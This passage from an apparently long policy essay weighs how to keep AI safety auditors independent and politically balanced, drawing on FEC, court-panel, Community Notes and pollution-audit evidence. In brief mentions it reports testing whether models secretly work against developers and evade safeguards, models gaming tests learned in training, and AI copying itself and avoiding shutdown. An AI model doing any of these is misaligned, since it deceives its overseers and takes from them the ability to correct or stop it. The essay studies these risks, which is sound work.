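Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two planned reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

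These terms protect unwelcome findings better than a veto would. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like contracting for OpenAI, since its reports are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that might one day sell itself to the firm it examines has a financial interest that would be a serious problem under accountants' rules.

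METR refuses funding from AI labs, which removes the most obvious form of dependence on them, but it still relies on OpenAI for access to unreleased models, training records and staff. Without that access, assessors such as METR and Apollo could do little more than send prompts like anyone else. OpenAI decides who gets it, so an assessor that offends the company risks being left out of the next round.

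### Does an auditor's politics change the findings?

The best evidence that professionals' politics can change their conclusions comes from finance. In *Partisan Professionals* (2021), the economists Elisabeth Kempf and Margarita Tsoutsoura studied analysts at credit rating agencies, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts. They used voter records to identify the analysts' parties, then compared analysts from different parties who rated the same company in the same quarter.

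Analysts whose party did not hold the White House lowered ratings more often. The company's condition can't explain this, because both analysts were rating the same company. Nor can one party being stricter in general, because the stricter party changed with the president. The two parties' analysts diverged sharply around the 2016 election. The most likely explanation is that people are more pessimistic about the economy when the other party is in charge, and that some of this pessimism affects analysts' ratings. The downgrades also affected the prices of the companies' securities, which cost investors money.

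This can happen without anyone cheating. The analysts had training, formal methods and reputations to protect, and most probably believed they were being objective. A code of conduct that forbids deliberate bias would not have caught the problem.

Some of this probably applies to AI safety auditors, who also have to judge the chance of a bad outcome from incomplete evidence, and have less of it than credit analysts do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that models may do well on the existing tests only because they learned to game them in training. The more room the methods leave for judgment, the more an auditor's general optimism or pessimism can affect the verdict. Credit analysts also eventually learn which companies defaulted, but an auditor who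 misjudges the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe may not find out until it is too late.

Neither the size nor the direction of the effect can be applied to AI auditors, however. The credit study measured party membership and confidence in the economy, while the argument about METR concerns a movement and its fear of AI. People in either party may be relaxed about AI or terrified of it. The credit researchers also had a long record of ratings to compare, often with several analysts covering one company. Only a handful of outsiders have examined the same frontier model with comparable access, so nobody can yet run the same test on AI auditors.

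An auditor's outlook should also matter more when judging risk in a safety audit than when measuring what a model can do. Two auditors who count how many hacking tasks a model completes should get nearly the same number, whatever they think of effective altruism, but they could easily disagree about whether that number makes the risk "low". The most important conclusions in METR's October review were judgments of this kind.

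An auditor's politics bear more directly on a test of political slant than an analyst's do on an assessment of a manufacturer's debts. An auditor who wants to cut police budgets, for example, already has an opinion on the question the model is answering. In the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, Americans of both parties agreed on the direction of the models' slant but not on its strength. An auditor's party might likewise affect the size of a reported slant more than its direction.

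Political influence is also easier to detect in slant tests. An evaluator can show the same model answers to people from both parties and publish the difference in their ratings. Anyone who distrusts the result can send the same prompts to the model and read the replies. By contrast, readers can't see most of the evidence behind METR's November assessment.

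## Can political balance among auditors be made meaningful?

The credit analysts whose politics affected their ratings were probably trying to be objective, so telling AI auditors to be fair is unlikely to be enough. To rely less on auditors' good intentions, an institution can give rival parties seats on the body that decides, publish only findings that people in opposing camps accept, stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors, or have opposing groups design the test together. Each approach has been tried, though mostly outside AI.

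### An even split between the parties

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the rules on money in federal elections, has six members, of whom no more than three may belong to the same party. It needs four votes to open an investigation or penalise anyone, so neither party's members can punish the other party's candidates on their own. Congress created the commission with the Watergate scandal in mind. Senator Alan Cranston warned at the time that "future imperial presidents" might use such a body to harass people (quoted in Smith, 2019, *Oversight of the Federal Election Commission*).

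Critics of the FEC usually complain that it ties too often to enforce the law. The Brennan Center, which wants stricter enforcement, reports that Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, found ties on at least one alleged violation in 4.2 percent of cases in 2006 and 37.5 percent in 2016. Three Republican commissioners, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, later gave Congress figures in *Supplemental Responses* for 451 cases that had reached a closed meeting and ended by May 2023. In 64 percent of these cases, at least one vote ended with neither side reaching four, but every substantive vote ended that way in only 14 percent. Including the 168 cases commissioners had settled without a meeting lowers these figures to 46.7 and 10.3 percent.

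A case can include many votes, so one measure counts a tie over the size of a fine as deadlock even if all six members later agree on the outcome. The lower figures are therefore a better guide to how often the commission fails to resolve a case. They may still understate the problem, because Smith concedes that the commission probably ties more often on important and controversial questions.

Smith, who chairs the Institute for Free Speech, a group that opposes many campaign finance rules, thinks these tie votes are a safeguard. If commissioners always vote with their party, a seventh member would let one party punish the other. The Federal Communications Commission, which has an odd number of members, split three to two along party lines on 26 percent of its major orders under one recent chairman. Smith argues that if the FEC found candidates liable by party-line votes, the public would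 have good reason to doubt its verdicts. Even reformers who dislike the equal split have defended disputed investigations by pointing out that at least one Republican voted for them.

This is a strong argument for a body that can punish people. But a complaint at the FEC fails if the vote is tied, so a tie favours the accused. An AI audit board with six seats would also have to decide what a tie means. If a tie allows a company to release its model, members who favour fast development can win by refusing to agree, and if it blocks the release, cautious members can do the same. A board that only publishes reports could avoid this by publishing both opinions.

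An even split also depends on members continuing to represent their side. In 2024 one Democrat on the Federal Election Commission began voting with the three Republicans to loosen fundraising limits, according to AllSides' *How the Federal Election Commission Went From Deadlock to Deregulation* (2024). In 2025 President Trump fired another Democrat, Ellen Weintraub, and other departures left the commission with two members. It could not open an investigation for more than 19 months, including most of the midterm campaign (Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*). Stalled cases rose from 154 to 307 in a year, according to Public Citizen.

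Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that on 7 December 2026 the Senate was about to vote on a group of nominees that included two Republicans for the FEC. They would bring the commission to four members. Since enforcement decisions would still need four votes, every one would have to be unanimous.

### Party caps after *Trump v. Slaughter*

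Many other agencies have a party cap, which usually limits either party to a bare majority of the seats. Piper's *Dismantling Independence* lists 33 full-time federal boards and commissions, 23 of which have some rule of this kind. Sceptics long suspected that presidents got around the caps by choosing members of the other party who agreed with them.

*Partisan Balance With Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018) tested this by using campaign donations to estimate the politics of 578 appointees to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014. The caps had at most a modest effect until the early 1990s. After that, Democratic presidents tended to appoint quite conservative Republicans, and George W. Bush tended to appoint quite liberal Democrats, probably because few liberal Republicans or conservative Democrats remained to choose from. Feinstein and Hemel stress that they measured the variety of opinion on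 these commissions, not whether it improved decisions.

A cap is of little use if the president can dismiss the other party's members. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3, striking down the FTC's protection against removal and overruling what remained of a 1935 precedent that had supported it. The majority reasoned that people who exercise the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. On this view, independence from the president mostly makes officials more dependent on Congress. The Court left open whether the Federal Reserve is different.

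The ruling did not abolish party caps. As the law firm Cooley explains in *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Authority Over Independent Federal Agencies*, whom the president may fire is a separate question from whom the president may appoint. But a cap usually limits how many seats one party can hold without guaranteeing the other party any. No more than three of the five members of the Securities and Exchange Commission may share a party, for example, but the president can leave the other two seats empty. Even before the ruling, Piper found that nearly 40 percent of the boards with party-balance rules had no Democrats. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had only one of its five members.

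FEC commissioners never had legal protection against removal, only a custom that presidents respected. Executive Functions' *The Federal Election Commission After Slaughter* argues that presidents now have even less reason to respect it, and that neither party would have agreed to create the commission if presidents could freely remove its members. In July Trump removed the remaining members of another bipartisan body, the Election Assistance Commission, and a White House official cited the Slaughter decision (WHYY's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission*).

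Congress could still create an AI audit board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, but it probably couldn't protect its members from being removed at will if the board had real power over companies. A contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation writes that a commission's members are now presumptively removable at will if it can make binding rules, investigate and enforce, or sue on the government's behalf. A board that only examined models with their developers' consent and published its findings might fall outside the ruling, since the Court accepted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, but nobody has tested that in court. Such a board would also depend on companies for access, as METR does now.

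### What one colleague from the other side changes

A party could instead have a say in the audit but no power to veto it. American appeals courts offer unusually good evidence on this because they generally assign cases to three judges at random. *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Ellman and Schkade, 2003) studied politically contested subjects such as affirmative action, sex discrimination and environmental rules, and classified judges by the party of the president who appointed them.

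| Judges on the panel | Liberal rulings |
|---|---|
| Three Democratic appointees | 61% |
| Two Democratic, one Republican | 50% |
| One Democratic, two Republican | 39% |
| Three Republican appointees | 34% |

The gap between the two kinds of one-party panel is 27 percentage points, but the gap between the two kinds of mixed panel is only 11. So if every panel had to be mixed, the chance assignment of judges would matter less than half as much. The lone judge from one party can't block a decision, because the other two have enough votes to decide the case. But they may find that judge persuasive, want to avoid a dissent, or worry that a dissent would expose a weak argument.

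Kastellec developed a theory about the last of these in *Hierarchical and Collegial Politics on the U.S. Courts of Appeals*. It predicts that one judge from the other party will have more influence when the Supreme Court shares that judge's views, because a dissent is then more of a threat. By analogy, a dissenting AI auditor will have more influence if a regulator, a buyer or the press is likely to act on the dissent.

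The moderating effect did not appear in cases on abortion and the death penalty, where Sunstein and colleagues found that judges voted with their convictions whoever sat beside them. A test of political slant most needs moderation on subjects like these. Partisan differences also extend well beyond famous controversies. In *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, Cohen (2024) studied about 650,000 decisions and found that judges' party ties helped to predict outcomes in categories covering more than 90 percent of cases. Panels with more Democratic appointees were more likely to favour the side that seemed weaker, such as a prisoner suing the government.

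Party differences also seem to have grown. Cohen and Dehejia report in *Judges Judging Judges* that appeals judges became clearly polarised in how they treat trial judges' decisions only after 2000. The typical reversal rate was 39 percent, and an all-Democratic panel was about 9 percentage points more likely than an all-Republican one to reverse a Republican trial judge. *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?* (2026) finds that Trump's appointees dissent from liberal majorities more often than other Republican appointees do, but panels that include them do not reach more conservative results.

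An audit team could copy the mixed panel with little effort by including one qualified person from outside the majority's camp and guaranteeing that person the right to publish a dissent. This would probably make verdicts less extreme, but not necessarily more accurate, since the studies measured which way judges ruled, not whether they were right.

### Notes that both camps find helpful

X's Community Notes doesn't reserve seats for anyone. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, other users rate them, and an algorithm decides which notes everybody sees. Stefan Wojcik and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the system's original name, described how it separates a note's general helpfulness from its appeal to one viewpoint. It predicts each rating, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), with this formula:

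predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, iᵤ is how generous the user's ratings are, and iₙ is how helpful people in general find the note. The last term measures the match between the user's viewpoint, fᵤ, and the note's, fₙ. The formula predicts a higher rating when the two have the same sign and a lower one when they have opposite signs. The algorithm isn't given users' party affiliations. It estimates all these numbers together by finding the values that best reproduce the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is heavier on iₙ than on the viewpoint terms, so when shared politics can explain a note's popularity, the algorithm tends to attribute the popularity to politics rather than to general helpfulness. In the published version, a note appears if iₙ reaches about 0.40.

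Suppose 100 residents rate two notes on a post about police funding. Ninety want to move money to social services (fᵤ = 1) and ten don't (fᵤ = −1). The first note accuses the police union of greed. All 90 supporters find it helpful, and none of the ten opponents do. The second note corrects an out-of-date burglary figure, and 80 percent of each group find it helpful. For simplicity, let μ be 0.3 and iᵤ be 0 for everyone, and ignore the penalties.

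| | Note on the union | Note on burglaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters' average rating | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Opponents' average rating | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Average of all 100 ratings | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Viewpoint, fₙ | 0.5 | 0 |
| General helpfulness, iₙ | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The first note would win a simple vote, but only the second passes 0.40. The algorithm attributes much of the first note's popularity to viewpoint, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 gives the supporters' rating of 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 gives the opponents' rating of 0. Adding another thousand supporters wouldn't help the first note in this simplified version, because their ratings would add no new information about their camp. Maximum equal approval rewards much the same quality in a chatbot's answers, but the evaluator has to define the camps first.

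The notes that pass seem to be reliable. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) checked 205 displayed notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5 percent of them entirely accurate. But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) found that more than 90 percent of 1.76 million notes written between 2021 and March 2025 never reached the public. Many of those were probably wrong, redundant or unnecessary, so the 90 percent figure isn't a failure rate. A smaller study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a group that has often criticised X, is more worrying. It found 283 misleading posts about the US election for which users had written accurate notes, and 74 percent of those posts didn't display the notes.

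Auditors could use the algorithm to decide which complaints about a chatbot deserve attention. Few unfair complaints would get through, but a real slant might never appear in the report if one camp didn't want to admit it. An auditor could reduce this problem by publishing a separate list of complaints that only one camp supports, labelled as disputed.

### Panels of ordinary people

A panel can also give each camp equal weight without an algorithm, as in the ratings of news sites that Mosleh and colleagues used. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019) found that such ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but all but one of the mainstream sites still scored higher than every hyper-partisan or fake one.

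The panels did much worse without ratings from people who had never heard of a site. Distrust of unfamiliar sites evidently helped, since most of the fake ones were obscure. But that distrust would also count against a good new site, and a panel could make the same mistake about a little-known AI company.

Judging individual articles is harder. Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2021) gave 207 articles to three fact-checkers and 1,128 Americans, most of whom had no special knowledge of the subjects. The average rating from a small, politically balanced group agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. But the fact-checkers often disagreed. William Godel and colleagues (2021) had less success with popular articles that people rated within days of publication, before professional fact-checks were widely available.

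The council could form such a panel for its chatbot with 20 residents from each side of the police debate, show them a few hundred answers without the company's name, and publish each side's ratings separately. An AI grader could then rate thousands more answers, and comparing its ratings with the panel's would show whether it leaned toward one side. The panel would not help determine whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work.

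### Who picks the auditor, and who pays

Balanced raters can't stop a company from hiring the most lenient auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious that problem can be and how much improving the rules can help. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator and 473 industrial plants. The law already required plants like these to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution.

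For two years, about half the plants continued as before, choosing their own auditors and paying them directly. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- they paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central pool;
- they sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements;
- in the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings proved accurate.

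Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The second team found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as one would expect if they were making the numbers up. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

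Some of the auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from finding better people. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. An AI scheme that copied only the central pool might achieve much less.

An AI evaluation clearinghouse would apply this design to frontier models. Every large developer would pay into a fund, and the clearinghouse would use the money to pay an evaluator it assigns from an approved list and a second team that repeats part of the work. If the evaluator invents 20 of 200 test results and the second team repeats 20 tests chosen at random, there is about an 89 percent chance that the team will repeat at least one of the invented ones.

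Repeat tests work best where there is a right answer, so they would help less with judgments about catastrophic risk. Random assignment also requires a varied list of auditors. If they all have the same friends and donors, as Bak-Coleman suspects of many AI evaluators, choosing among them at random won't make the audit more independent.

Accreditation would create that list by setting minimum standards for auditors. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which the former OpenAI policy adviser Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, wants to develop standards for frontier AI audits but doesn't plan to perform the audits itself, so different organizations would write the standards and apply them. Accreditation would still be open to political influence, because somebody has to run the accreditor. The board that oversees the auditors of American companies answers to the Securities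 and Exchange Commission, whose leaders forced out one board chair in 2021 and another in 2025, each time within months of a new president taking office.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that the government set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, likewise proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. Competition between regulators might produce better methods than a government office could. But companies would choose their own regulator and could pick a lenient one. The government would therefore have to revoke lenient regulators' licences, and officials could use that power against regulators they disliked.

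Regulated companies tend to resist losing the choice of auditor. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain securities, so that banks couldn't shop for a generous rating. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never adopted it.

### Rivals who write the test together

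Most of these designs look for auditors or raters whom both sides can accept, but a rival audit uses people with a known stake. For the council's chatbot, the police union and the campaign to move its money might each submit 100 requests. An administrator would write a mirror image of each request to pair with it. Before the test, both groups would agree on the scoring rule and the pass mark and deposit them with a third party. Afterwards, each group could publish a dissent along with the results.

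Suppose the chatbot treats both sides equally in 96 of the union's 100 pairs and 82 of the campaign's 100. A tester who wrote only questions like the union's would have reported 96 percent and missed most of the problem. The campaign knew where to look because its volunteers had been getting poor answers. Publishing both figures is more useful than the combined 89 percent, because the difference shows the developer which kinds of request to fix.

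Agreeing on the method beforehand matters because researchers can reach different answers from the same data. George Borjas and Nate Breznau (2024) examined an experiment in which 71 teams used one dataset to study whether immigration reduces public support for welfare. Teams of researchers who favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects than teams who opposed it, largely because they analysed the data differently. A team can still choose a slanted method in advance, so its rivals must also accept the method.

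Rivals don't need to end up agreeing. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for about eight weeks. At the end, the typical worried participant put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12 percent, both close to where they had started. But the groups identified evidence that would change their minds. One of the most useful questions was whether METR or a similar body would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Both groups cared about the result, although they expected different ones.

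Rival audits have their own problems. Someone has to decide which groups count as rivals, and a well-funded lobby can write better questions than a few volunteers. Either group can submit trick questions, so each might be allowed to strike out some of the other's. Some tests also can't be published safely, because questions about making a nerve agent, together with the model's successful answers, would help people trying to make one.

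### What party labels leave out

Many disputes about AI don't divide along American party lines. Three Democrats and three Republicans on an audit board might all want companies to build faster, or might all fear a catastrophe. The board would satisfy a cap of three members per party but be one-sided on the question that matters most in a safety audit. The METR dispute is mainly about that question, not about taxes or abortion. An even split between American parties also wouldn't help show whether a chatbot is fair about a border dispute between India and Pakistan. The auditor would need raters from both countries for that.

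Community Notes is more flexible because it infers the camps from users' ratings. But it gives each user a single viewpoint score, so it mainly captures the largest division. If raters differ most over party politics and less over how fast AI should develop, a finding could pass by pleasing people in both parties who are cautious about AI. A rival audit can include whichever groups disagree about the issue, which is its main advantage over reserved seats.

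Reserved seats can also reward loyalty more than skill. The genuine partisans Feinstein and Hemel found are useful for balance, but party leaders choose them partly because they are reliable. Since the Slaughter decision, members the president can fire also have a reason to please the president. In a small field, there may also be too few experts to choose from. If only 40 people were qualified to inspect frontier models and six of them were Republicans, a board with three Republican seats would have to recruit half of those six, whoever they were. Lay panels avoid this shortage by drawing many raters at random, but they only work for tasks that don't need experts.

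The designs also differ in what happens when people can't agree. The FEC closes the case, and Community Notes leaves the post without a note, so in both systems the public may not learn that half the participants saw a problem. Assigned auditors can't deadlock, because each writes a single report, but that report may hide a judgment another auditor would have made differently. Rival audits and mixed panels with published dissents make the disagreement visible, so they are safer where the auditor's job is to inform people. A regulator that has to allow or forbid a release also needs a rule for ties.

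### Which audits need political balance

Party balance among auditors adds almost nothing when they measure what a model can do, but it matters when they decide how much risk to accept. So the need for balance varies with the task, even within one audit.

| Task | Political balance | What else matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring political slant | Essential among question-writers and raters | Hidden model names, repeatable tests |
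| Labelling hate speech or misinformation | Essential among labellers | Publishing the disputed examples |
| Counting hacking tasks or testing for weapons knowledge | Not needed | Technical skill, access, financial independence |
| Checking whether a company followed its own safety policy | Not needed | Access to records and staff, financial independence |
| Judging the overall risk of catastrophe | Balance between cautious and optimistic experts, not parties | Published dissents |
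| Deciding how much risk to accept | Needed, through an accountable body | A clear rule for ties |

A rule against partisan auditors would be a poor substitute for this division of work, because an auditor with no party may still depend on the company for its next contract. Even on tasks that don't need party balance, an auditor's strong views are a reason for another team to repeat the work.

The audits that six companies promised in the White House accord mostly belong in the middle of the table. The accord's failure to define independence or conflicts of interest is therefore a more serious gap than its lack of party balance. The companies could close part of that gap without a new law by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.
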